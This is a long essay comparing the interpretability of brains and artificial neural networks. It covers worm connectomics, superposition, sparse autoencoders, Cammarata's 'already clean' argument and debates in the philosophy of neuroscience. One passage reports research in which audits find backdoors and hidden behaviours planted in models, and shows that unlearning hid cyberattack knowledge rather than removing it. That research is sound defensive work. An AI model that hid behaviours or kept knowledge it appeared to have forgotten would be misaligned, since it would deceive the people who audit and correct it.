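Researchers still do not understand the worm's 300 neurons, but the map from 1986 did not give them all the information they need. It left out the strengths of the connections and the signals that don't travel through the wiring. In 2023, Randi and colleagues published measurements of how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. They used light to activate one neuron and filmed the others to see which responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells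 they have no synapse with. The worm can make over 300 small signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

Nobody has ever had full access to a worm's nervous system, so studies of the worm can't settle whether full access is enough to explain behaviour. They do show that a complete wiring map is not enough, even when there are few neurons. Someone who had the wiring of a 300-unit artificial network but none of its weights would have trouble too. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed to get the missing information by systematically activating the worm's neurons until they knew how each one responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. If they succeeded and still could not explain the worm's behaviour,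 that would be much better evidence that access matters less than people assume.

Artificial networks already provide evidence of that kind, as Gao and Ganguli observed. Barrett and colleagues make the same point about networks such as AlexNet, an image-recognition network with 60 million weights. They conclude that neuroscientists need better tools for recording and mapping brains, but that these tools will not be enough without better methods of analysis and, eventually, quantitative theories.

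Barrett and colleagues expect brains to be even harder to understand than artificial networks, because brains are much more complicated and researchers have less access to them. That is a reasonable guess, but greater complexity doesn't always make a system harder to understand. A large library with a catalogue is easier to use than a small one with its books in random order, and some features of brains might help researchers the way a catalogue helps readers.

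### Ways in which brains may be easier

*The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that brains are more interpretable than the artificial networks of its time. It asks readers to imagine that an alien has given us a collection of AI systems, some as clever as rats and some as clever as people. We can't copy them, pause them or run them again. Each has learned from different data, which we don't have. We have only 1960s tools and can put at most ten electrodes into each system. The electrodes are much larger than the circuits, so they can only measure or affect the average activity of many parts.

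In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found that an electric current in certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward and changes how the rat behaves. Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963. According to the post, the method has worked in every vertebrate tested, so brains must be organised in a way that makes them easier to interpret.

The post counts a system as interpretable if people can either understand its algorithms or usefully change its behaviour. The reward experiments show useful changes in behaviour much more clearly than they show an understanding of the algorithms. A commenter on the post distinguishes real interpretability, a top-to-bottom understanding of what a system does and why, from an "ersatz" kind that consists of useful clues. Knowing where to put an electrode is a clue of this kind. The author replied that the two lie on a spectrum, and that better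 explanations cover more of the factors that determine behaviour.

Reward is also an unusually favourable example for brains. An animal needs some signal inside its head that marks an outcome as good, and scientists had to find it. In an artificial network, people write the measure of success, and the training program usually calculates it outside the network. Some programs also estimate their own success, and engineers can read that estimate directly. The same commenter recalls that during matches, the engineers behind AlphaGo watched its estimate of whether it would win.

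The post also gives explanations unrelated to how brains are organised. Neuroscientists may have oversold their results, and far more work has gone into understanding brains than networks. But its author doesn't think these are the whole story and suggests several features of brains that might help, probably the most important being their layout.

#### Regions and layout

A neuron's location in the brain gives some indication of what it does. Nearby neurons often do related work, and the same functions tend to be in roughly the same places in different people and even different species. This is why an electrode that affects thousands of cells at once can have a specific effect, and a similar one in another animal. According to the post, one reason for this organization may be that spreading a computation over long distances uses more energy.

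In a standard artificial network, a unit's position within its layer has no effect on the network's outputs. If we swap h1 and h2 in the small network, together with their connections, the outputs stay the same. A layer of 1,000 units has more than 10^2567 possible orders, all of which give the same outputs. So the tenth unit in one trained network has no particular relationship to the tenth unit in another, or to the eleventh unit in its own. An experimenter who could record only the average of neighbouring units would learn almost nothing. In this respect, it may well be harder to find where a function is carried out in a network than in a brain. Wang and Veitch found that edits to randomly chosen parts of a language model often worked as well as edits to carefully chosen ones, which is consistent with this.

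Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment suggesting that brains are also limited in how they can rearrange their activity. Animals learned to control a device through electrodes in their brains, and the experimenters then changed how the device translated activity into movement. The animals could adapt when the new translation required combinations of activity that their neurons already tended to produce, but not otherwise. A description of those combinations would therefore stay useful while the animals learned something new. An artificial network with fixed weights is even more stable, but a description of it may no longer be accurate after further training.

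However, artificial networks have more in common than their layout suggests. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that networks with different designs sometimes learn the same weights between the same kinds of units, which he calls universality. Some of these units resemble cells that neuroscientists have found in humans. Barrett and colleagues cite more qualified evidence. Networks trained on one task from different starting weights partly agreed in what groups of their units represented, even though individual units differed, and two networks with different designs were similar in their early layers but not in their late ones.

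A researcher who understands one network may therefore be able to apply that knowledge to another, although she will have to search for the matching units. With full access, a computer can do the search. The orderly layout of brains greatly helps researchers who have only a few large electrodes, but it matters less to someone who can record every unit. It makes up for some of the access neuroscientists lack, but that does not mean brains are easier to understand overall.

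#### Sparse connections

The post also argues that brains may represent things more neatly because each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. Suppose a unit has to detect whether a picture contains a tree. If it receives signals from every unit in the previous layer, it can combine them, so the information about "tree" can be scattered over many units. When the unit can have only a few connections, it helps if a single unit represents "tree". A sparsely connected network would therefore have more units that are meaningful on their own.

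Brains don't always work this way. The brainstem cells Robinson recorded carried mixtures of several commands. Networks also don't have to be densely connected. Barrett and colleagues report that researchers have removed more than 85% of the weights from some networks with little loss of performance. These sparser networks may not be easier to understand, but researchers can make them and test whether they are.

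#### Noise

Lillicrap and Kording mentioned noise as another feature that might make brains easier to understand. On this argument, a brain can't rely on a tiny difference in one cell's activity, because random variation would hide it. Important information has to survive that variation, so neuroscientists can ignore the finest details and may need to record only some of the cells. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that if the activity of a large group of neurons follows a few shared patterns, a small number of measurements is enough to work out what those patterns are doing.

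The LessWrong post gives a reason to expect the opposite, based on dropout, a training method that deliberately makes artificial networks less reliable by silencing randomly chosen units. If each unit has a 10% chance of being silent, a network with only one unit for "tree" loses the concept one time in ten. With two units, it loses the concept one time in a hundred, and with three, one time in a thousand. So the network learns to spread each concept over several units, which makes it harder to say what any one of them is for.

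Both arguments can be right because they concern different tasks. Noise may make it easier to read what a group of cells represents but harder to explain what each cell contributes. A surgeon connecting a robotic arm to a patient's brain mainly needs to read the group's activity, while a scientist studying how the brain computes the movement also needs some explanation of what individual cells contribute.

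#### Copying what helps

If sparse connections or separate regions do make brains easier to understand, engineers can build them into artificial networks, as the LessWrong post proposes. Evolution did not select brains for interpretability, so people who aim for it should be able to do better. One proposal is to train networks with a penalty for having most of their units active at once, in the hope that small, separate circuits will form.

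Another proposal uses a method that finds the units a language model relies on for a particular fact, such as the capital of France. Researchers could silence those units, measure how much less likely the model becomes to give the right answer, and train it to make that drop as large as possible. This would encourage the model to keep each fact where the method can find it. According to the post, a network might learn to score well on this measure without becoming easier to understand. But researchers can at least train hundreds of networks in different ways and compare them, whereas neuroscientists have to study the brains that evolution produced.

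## What full access to artificial networks has explained so far

If full access makes artificial networks easier to understand than brains, it should have produced some explanations by now. Finding them is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out from a trained network's weights and activations what its parts compute. Its results differ in how much they explain:

- **labelling a unit** means saying what makes it active;
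- **explaining a circuit** means saying how connected units together produce a result;
- **predicting behaviour** means saying what the network will do in cases nobody has tried.

Correctly labeling what a unit detects does not necessarily explain how the network uses it. For example, changing the weight from h2 to the output makes the first small network compute a different function, even though h2 still detects when both inputs are on.

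### The unit for cats and cars

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of the image network InceptionV1. The study presented individual units as the building blocks of vision networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. For example, if one unit detects wheels and another detects windows, a researcher can follow their weights to a later unit and explain how that unit detects cars.

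One unit in InceptionV1 responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to a description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Researchers call a unit that responds to several things that seem unrelated a polysemantic neuron. Such units make circuits hard to explain. When this one is active, a researcher can't tell whether the image contains a cat or a car, or which of the two each outgoing connection is for. Language models have polysemantic units too. In one small model, a single unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

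In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used the language model GPT-4 to describe the units in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The project could interpret only 1.7% (about 5,200) of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 units, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

### Five concepts in two units

The leading explanation for polysemantic units was superposition, in which unrelated concepts share units. For example, two units whose activations can be positive or negative can represent five concepts. Each concept gets its own pair of activations, and the five pairs can be plotted as evenly spaced points on a circle.

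| Concept | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Drum | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a concept, a later unit multiplies each of the two current activations by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the products. If a picture contains only a dog, the score for "dog" is 1, the scores for "apple" and "drum" are 0.31, and those for "heart" and "boat" are −0.81. With a threshold of 0.5, later units correctly classify all five concepts as present or absent.

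The scheme can fail when two concepts appear together. If a picture contains a dog and a heart, their activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59. The scores for "dog" and "heart" are then 0.19 each, while the score for "apple" is 0.62, so the network detects neither the dog nor the heart and wrongly detects an apple.

This is still worthwhile if the concepts rarely appear together. Suppose each appears in one picture in a hundred, independently of the others. About one picture in 20 contains at least one of them, but only about one in 2,000 contains a pair that causes such a mistake.

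Someone who recorded only unit A would find that it responds strongly to dogs and weakly to apples and drums. Looking for a link between the three would be a waste of time, because the network would have worked just as well with the concepts in another order around the circle. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks can store concepts this way, but said it was "very unclear" which of its findings apply to real networks.

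### Undoing superposition

If concepts do share units, researchers need to separate them before they can label anything. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. In outline, it works like this:

1. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations of a group of units at each word.
2. The autoencoder turns each record into a longer list of numbers, one for each *feature*. A feature is a candidate concept, and its number shows how strongly it is present.
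3. Every feature has a fixed pattern of unit activations. The autoencoder multiplies each pattern by its feature's number and adds up the results, to reconstruct the original record.
4. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature numbers. The penalty drives most of them to zero, so that only a few features describe any one word.
5. Researchers read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label.

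In the example with two units, an autoencoder could have five features with the patterns in the table, or features that simply copy A and B. For activations of 0.31 and 0.95, the penalty would be 0.31 + 0.95 = 1.26 for a mixture of A and B but only 1 for an apple, so it favours "apple". The same penalty would make the autoencoder mistake a dog plus a heart for an apple, just as the network does. The activations for a dog plus a heart are exactly 0.62 times those for an apple, and the penalty is lower for 0.62 of an apple than for one dog and one heart.

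Researchers at Anthropic published the best-known early result in 2023. They decomposed 512 units of a very simple language model into more than 4,000 features, many of which had much clearer meanings than the units. One seemed to stand for God. In 2024 they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how boosting this feature made Claude bring up the bridge even when it was irrelevant. This showed that the feature affects what Claude writes, but Wang and Veitch found that a successful edit doesn't prove that a concept is located where the edit was made.

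### Good scores on random networks

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts the disappointments of the next two years. Methods that had worked on very simple models failed on real ones, and teams that decomposed the same model reported different features. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. Simpler methods generally did as well as features, or better, at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

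Researchers also tried autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models have learned nothing, so a good measure of whether an autoencoder has found learned concepts should give them a low score. Commonly used overall scores were often similar for trained and untrained models. One possible reason is that text mixes many concepts, and a random network passes on much of that structure. An autoencoder can then find a feature for Korean text, for example, that reflects the input rather than anything the network learned. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but a good average score doesn't show which ones.

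Researchers could catch this mistake because they can randomise every weight in a network and repeat the analysis, while a neuroscientist who finds apparently meaningful patterns in a brain has no brain with random synapses for comparison. In January 2025, more than 20 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long list of what remained to be done. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, came to think that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

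### A rhyme planned in advance

Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile moved from single features to circuits. In March 2025 they introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrived at one output. The points are active features, and the arrows show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 and acts on another with a strength of 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature.

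TIME describes a test in which the researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line. Claude wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active at the break between the lines, and Claude wrote its line to end in "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end.

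This finding is more than a label, because it shows something about the order in which Claude does things. It also shows that we can infer little from knowing that a language model learned by predicting the next piece of text, which Vannacci treats as knowledge of its operating principle. Someone who knew only that could easily have concluded, as the researchers did, that Claude wouldn't plan ahead.

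TIME compares the method to a brain scan that shows in "perfect HD" what is active. The recorded activations are exact, but the explanation depends on features that come from a model trained to stand in for the original network, and these may not match the network's own mechanisms. A graph also covers only one output, so the graph for this couplet doesn't show whether Claude plans its rhymes in a sonnet or plans anything in an essay.

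### The cat-and-car unit again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew much of the case for superposition that he had helped to make. He argues that researchers can study a network's own units without first untangling them, because most units already make sense. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

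His best-known example is the unit that responds to cats and cars. After looking again at pictures he had seen hundreds of times, he proposed that their common feature was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it.

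These extra cases matter because anyone can find *something* that cats and cars have in common. A description that also covers which other pictures will and won't activate the unit can be tested. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to make clear that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature that connects them. So the older label wasn't false, but it left out this connection.

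Cammarata also reconsidered a circuit from *Zoom In*, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several units for dogs in the next layer. The researchers thought the network was storing the car feature there for later units to read back out, but he now says no later unit reads that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

#### How a unit acquires several meanings

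Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemantic units by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit starts with one meaning and acquires related ones during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who watched the unit develop could see the connection between "iy" and "do it yourself", which would seem an odd pair in the finished unit alone.

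In other cases, a unit's responses seem unrelated because the researcher is missing something. The blog thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a unit that responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of code from web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr". Another unit, which detects the *Titanic*, also appeared to respond to unrelated things because the program used to interpret it considered only the words before each activation. The unit was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

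Cammarata concludes that calling a unit polysemantic often reflects the observer's understanding more than the unit itself. A unit can therefore become less opaque without changing, as it also can under Humphreys' definition of opacity.

Almost none of the units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition had made the original units hard to interpret, the small versions should have combined unrelated things in single units. According to Cammarata, their units covered broader concepts instead. A small version might have one unit for cars in general, while a large one had units for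 many specific kinds.

This is better evidence than rereading a single unit, because it changes one possible cause at a time. Neuroscientists can't regrow the same brain with a different layout and the same lifetime of experience. The result also conflicts with Robinson's view in 1992 that hidden units would be harder to interpret in more complex tasks. Cammarata finds that larger models have narrower units, which are easier to recognise.

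But the interpretation still depends on judgement. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an imaginary unit that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The essay uses this example to illustrate Cammarata's idea, but it also shows the risk, since a researcher who tries hard enough can find a link between almost any six things. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda thinks the essay defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

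### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% don't measure the same thing

Much of the excitement about the essay came from its percentages. In 2023 Cammarata's project could interpret 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units from that model have one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

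A pole is one end of a unit's range of activations. In many recent language models, a unit multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two may mean different things. Cammarata counts the two poles separately.

| Result | Model | What he counted | What it had to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 units | A short description by GPT-4 accounts for over half of the variation in activation |
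| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 random units | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The requirement in the first row comes from *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, which gives the exact count as 5,203 units. The test is demanding. For example, the *Titanic* unit might have an activation of 6 at the word "Titanic", 4 at "voyage", 4 at "steam" and 0 at four other words. The description "mentions the *Titanic*" fits its strongest response, but the best prediction from that description is 6 for "Titanic" and 1.33, the average of the rest, for every other word. This accounts for only 47% of the variation, so the unit fails the 2023 test, even though someone judging whether it has one main meaning would probably say it does.

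Cammarata acknowledges that weak activations often make this difference. In the sets he has examined most closely, he puts the share closer to 97% if he considers only strong activations and asks whether a unit is something other than an arbitrary mixture, which is an easier test than whether it has one job.

Counting each unit's positive and negative poles separately also raises the result. A unit that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two successes, although it has two meanings. If 90% of poles have one main meaning and a unit's two poles are independent, only about 81% of units have one main meaning at each pole, and even those may have two meanings in total.

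Thezvi is therefore right that interpretability didn't jump from 1.7% to 90% on a like-for-like measure. The 70% figure is more comparable with the 1.7%, because both concern GPT-2 XL. The small sample of 500 units isn't a serious problem, since chance would normally shift the result by no more than about four percentage points. But the tests and tools were different. The model's weights haven't changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both, and the percentages don't show how much comes from each.

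Cammarata warns against relying on a single score. He writes that he removed the estimate from a draft, but early reviewers felt lost without even a rough number.

### Testing the labels

A fairer way to judge a description is to use it to predict what a unit will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, did this for the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper that Goodfire published on 10 November 2026. Many of the model's units are divided into groups called experts, and it uses only a few of these groups for each token (a word or piece of a word).

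They first tested how much of the activity matters by keeping only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen groups for every token and setting the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by just 2.9%. This gives some support to Cammarata's focus on strong activations, because the model predicts nearly as well without most of the weak ones.

AI agents then ran experiments on the units and wrote a description of each. Another model had to use the descriptions in several ways:

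- It judged whether a unit would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated a unit's activation token by token. When the researchers silenced a unit and used these estimates in its place, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could at best repair. This test covered only strong activations.
- It wrote new text to make units fire, and got stronger responses than any the researchers had found in ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

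The 95% is less impressive than it seems, because a model could also do well with a vague description. If a unit detects Colorado, "American states" could still work as a description, since few random passages mention any state. The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague label. Tigges and colleagues also looked at how earlier units drive each unit and how later ones use its output. They found that most units have either one role or one that matters overwhelmingly more than the rest, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

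Evidence from outside Goodfire followed within weeks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a unit fire and what it adds to a model's output. One unit in a Llama model fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two inputs that look unrelated. John does not appear in the unit's existing automatic description, which is based on what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

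That finding does not rule out units that add different things in different contexts, so a researcher may still need to know the context to say what a unit is doing. But it makes polysemantic units less of an obstacle than they seemed in 2020.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurements on 23 open models, with the limit of a 2.9% rise in loss, and reached a less reassuring conclusion. In four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their units for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have far more units, so the largest Gemma 3 still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

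Each unit in a larger model may therefore have a narrower role and be easier to label, but explaining why the model chose a particular word may take longer because there are many more units to follow.

### From labels to behaviour

Critics of Cammarata's essay have mostly questioned how much good labels would explain. Head Topics reports the objection that full understanding requires explaining how units connect to form circuits. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers may understand some of what a unit does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. The newspaper gives the joking example of a unit for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a unit for socks. Combinations are a real problem, because GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of units. Most of them probably don't matter, but a list of labels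 doesn't show which ones do.

Cammarata expects the opposite problem to become easier over time. He compares a network to a crossword, where each answer limits what the neighbouring answers can be, so understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding one part of it. He calls the idea that this might be most of what researchers need "highly speculative". Facts stored in language models give it some support. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, but those units generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so the researchers could still read the fact even though it was spread out.

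In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to use such knowledge by picking units based on what makes them fire and what they add to the output.

- As detectors of harmful text, the units generally did better than a search for keywords, but usually not as well as programs that researchers had trained on labelled examples.
- For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as methods that need training.
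- They helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

The last result comes closest to predicting behaviour. The researchers compared each unit in the retrained model with the same unit in the original, and looked for the units that caused the new behaviour. With this approach, an auditor can learn from the weights that a model will misbehave in some situation without first seeing it do so.

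They also examined "unlearning", extra training that should make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Afterwards, the model does badly on questions about the subject, so it seems to have forgotten it. But most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the units helped to show how. By looking inside the network, they corrected a conclusion that anyone would have drawn from its inputs and outputs, which Ashby's engineer could never do with the sealed box.

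The audited models had been tampered with in known ways, such as by adding a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when a certain trigger appears. The researchers could therefore check whether the auditor had found the tampering. If an auditor examines an ordinary model and finds nothing, she can't yet tell whether the model has no hidden behaviour or has some that her labels don't capture.

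## Whether an opaque model can explain the brain

Neuroscientists often study artificial networks to learn about the brain. They now use these networks to predict how neurons will respond, and critics complain that this replaces one black box with another. The complaint sounds like the claim that networks and brains are equally opaque, but it may require only that the network be somewhat opaque.

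### How researchers build and score a model of neurons

A common way to model neurons in the visual system has four steps:

1. Researchers train a network on a task such as naming the objects in photographs.
2. They show the same pictures to the network and to an animal, and record the network's units and the animal's neurons.
3. For each neuron, they search for a weighted sum of the units' activations that comes close to the neuron's firing rate.
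4. They use this sum to predict the neuron's responses to new pictures, and compare the predictions with recordings.

Some researchers train the network directly on the recordings instead of on the task. Either way, researchers need to test the model on new pictures, because a weighted sum of thousands of units can fit almost any set of responses used to choose its weights.

Suppose a neuron fires at 2, 4, 6 and 8 pulses a second for four new pictures, and the model predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8. Guessing the average rate of 5 every time would give squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, totalling 20. The model's squared errors total 2, a tenth as much, so statisticians say it "explains" 90% of the variance.

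Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, warns that this use of "explain" has little to do with scientific explanation, which answers a question about why something happens. Her example from hearing shows where the black-box complaint comes from. Researchers may want to know whether a brain region processes the frequencies in a sound and their timing separately or together. They can build one model for each possibility and see which better predicts the recordings. They know what they built into each model, so they can use the better one to answer their question.

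A network that has learned to classify sounds may predict the recordings better than any of these models. But nobody chose what its units respond to, so its better predictions don't answer the question. A critic can then say that researchers have two things they don't understand, the brain's auditory system and the network.

This criticism is fair, but it requires only that researchers don't yet know what the network's units represent. It would be just as fair if they could find out in a month but needed another century to learn the same about the brain's neurons.

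Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, come closer to claiming that networks and brains are equally opaque. They warn that neuroscientists risk replacing the brain with a network "of comparable complexity". Their warning concerns foundation models (large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks), including one that predicts activity in the mouse visual cortex. But two systems of similar complexity can differ in how hard they are to understand. Serre and Pavlick also recommend mechanistic interpretability as a way to turn such models into explanations, which would be poor advice if a network were as hard to study as a brain.

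### Chirimuuta's trade-off

Chirimuuta argues that prediction and understanding used to go together in neuroscience but no longer do. Her evidence comes from models of the visual system and the motor cortex, which developed in similar ways.

| Models | Visual system | Motor cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Early | A neuron adds up the light in some parts of the picture and subtracts the light in others | A neuron fires most for one preferred direction of movement |
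| Later, still written by hand | The same, plus simple formulas for how neurons affect each other | A similarly simple relation, plus an expectation of how the movement will continue |
| Artificial networks | The network learns the relation from recordings | The network learns the relation from recordings |

An early visual model might give a neuron's firing rate as three times the light in the centre of a patch minus twice the light around it, or zero if the result is negative. With 10 units of light in the centre and none around it, the neuron fires at 30. With 10 units in both places, it fires at 10. A reader can see from the formula, without calculating any cases, that small bright dots will excite the neuron and that uniform light will excite it much less. The model therefore passes the test that Gao and Ganguli borrowed from physics.

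Models of this kind predict fairly well how cells in the retina and the first visual area respond to dots and bars, but they fail on photographs. The later formulas for interactions between neurons didn't solve the problem. Networks did much better. In 2017, McIntosh and colleagues trained one on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of film. A version trained only on responses to random flicker could still predict responses to natural scenes fairly well, which the older models could not. The same year, Cadena and colleagues reported that networks also beat the best older models of the first visual area.

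However, the scientists couldn't write down the rule that the networks had learned. They also couldn't use a network as a picture of the neural circuit, because its units didn't stand for particular cells. Chirimuuta argues that this leaves unanswered the important question of why neurons compute this function and not another. With the older formulas, researchers could at least ask whether a function was an efficient way to encode what animals normally see, but they can't ask that about a function they can't state.

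Chirimuuta doesn't think networks are literally black boxes, but she expects the trade-off to remain even if they become easier to understand. In the published version of her article (2021), she writes that even if scientists could write out the networks' equations, these models would be "far less intelligible than their low-tech predecessors" (quoted in Crook and Kästner, *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*). The equations would have too many terms for anyone to see at a glance what changing one would do.

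Oddly, this implies that scientists gain understanding from false formulas. The formulas are false because neurons don't simply add and subtract light. Chirimuuta accepts this implication and holds that people often understand complicated things through useful distortions. One could object that the old formulas are approximately true. She answers that a simple formula can approximate almost anything if nobody limits the error, and neuroscientists found these errors too large.

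Her argument compares networks with older models, so it doesn't depend on networks and brains being equally opaque. A network could be far harder to understand than a one-line formula and still far easier than a brain. Her test of understanding may be too strict. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) points out that the test comes from physics, which has fundamental theories, whereas neuroscience has none and relies on many different kinds of model. The paper proposes a broader idea of what makes a model intelligible.

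### What Barak, Gao and Ganguli concluded

In 2017, the neuroscientist Omri Barak considered a trained neural network "vastly more accessible for research" than a brain. He thought that by taking such networks apart, researchers could find hypotheses about real circuits that they would not otherwise have considered. Two remarks by Barak that Chirimuuta cites can sound like support for the view that networks and brains are equally opaque. Barak observed that machine learning was becoming more opaque as its performance improved. He also called a network that researchers train only to turn given inputs into given outputs "somewhat of a black box", unlike one they design around a hypothesis about neurons.

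The other remark is that people know everything about a network's connections and training and still don't understand it. Gao and Ganguli (2015) made it in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, as part of a thought experiment about what neuroscientists would do if they could measure every neuron and connection in a circuit. The number of neurons that researchers could record at once, pulse by pulse, was doubling about every 7.4 years, so they would have to wait more than a century to record whole circuits in mammals. But they can already practise making sense of complete data from artificial networks.

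Gao and Ganguli did not expect this practice to reveal directly how brains work, because they considered brains "much more complex". They suggested studying all the networks that can perform a task instead of just one. Features that all these networks share would be good candidates to look for in a brain, since features that vary might be accidents of training.

The two small networks that detect "exactly one" show why this could work. One has a hidden unit that detects when both inputs are on, but the other doesn't, so a neuroscientist has little reason to expect such a unit in a brain that does the same task. But no single unit of the kind used in these networks can do the task, so a brain made of similar cells must use at least two. Researchers can learn this without knowing which network the brain resembles.

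### Understanding a model and understanding the brain

Crook and Kästner deny that any fundamental trade-off exists. They agree with Chirimuuta that simple models are easier to understand. But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and Crook and Kästner think Chirimuuta confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it can teach people about the brain. In their view, someone understands a phenomenon better the more she can predict roughly what will happen without exact calculation, answer questions about it, and say how to change it.

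They illustrate this with two imaginary scientists, Bob and Alice. Suppose a system's behaviour is the sum of five factors, each multiplied by a fixed number. The factors are 10, 10, 20, 10 and 10, and the multipliers are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the sum is 34. Bob's model just adds the first two factors, so he understands it perfectly, and he predicts 20. Alice's model has all five factors, but she forgets the last one and swaps the multipliers 0.9 and 0.7, so she predicts 35. Alice only partly understands her model, yet she has a better grasp of the system than Bob.

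The example shows that a half-understood model can be more useful than a fully understood one. But Alice could use her model only because she had a short list of multipliers, even if she mixed them up. A network with millions of weights doesn't come with such a list. A neuroscientist who can get predictions from the network only by running it is more like someone consulting an oracle than like Alice.

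Crook and Kästner partly address this by separating two reasons why networks are opaque. The first is that training doesn't supply an explanation, and the second is that any explanation researchers find may be complicated. They think researchers can solve the first problem by analysing the network after training, though they accept that it is uncertain how well this will work. They also think a complicated explanation can still be a good one.

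Their main evidence that it can work is a circuit in InceptionV1, the image network with the cat-and-car unit. Cammarata and colleagues reported in 2021 that more than 50,000 of its weights detect curves using an algorithm that can be described in a few sentences. They used their description to build a replacement circuit by hand, then checked whether it behaved like the original. This is stronger evidence than a label, because they couldn't have built a replacement from a vague description.

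Crook and Kästner propose that neuroscientists train networks on tasks that animals perform, compare the networks' behaviour with the animals', work out how the networks do the tasks, and then test whether brains do the same. Willeke and colleagues had taken some of these steps by 2023. They generated pictures that strongly excite neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the macaque visual system. The neurons fell into groups that preferred eye-like shapes, fur, grids or curves, and many resembled units in the artificial network InceptionV1. The researchers suggested using the network to predict how V4 neurons respond to boundaries between colours, then checking the predictions in monkeys.

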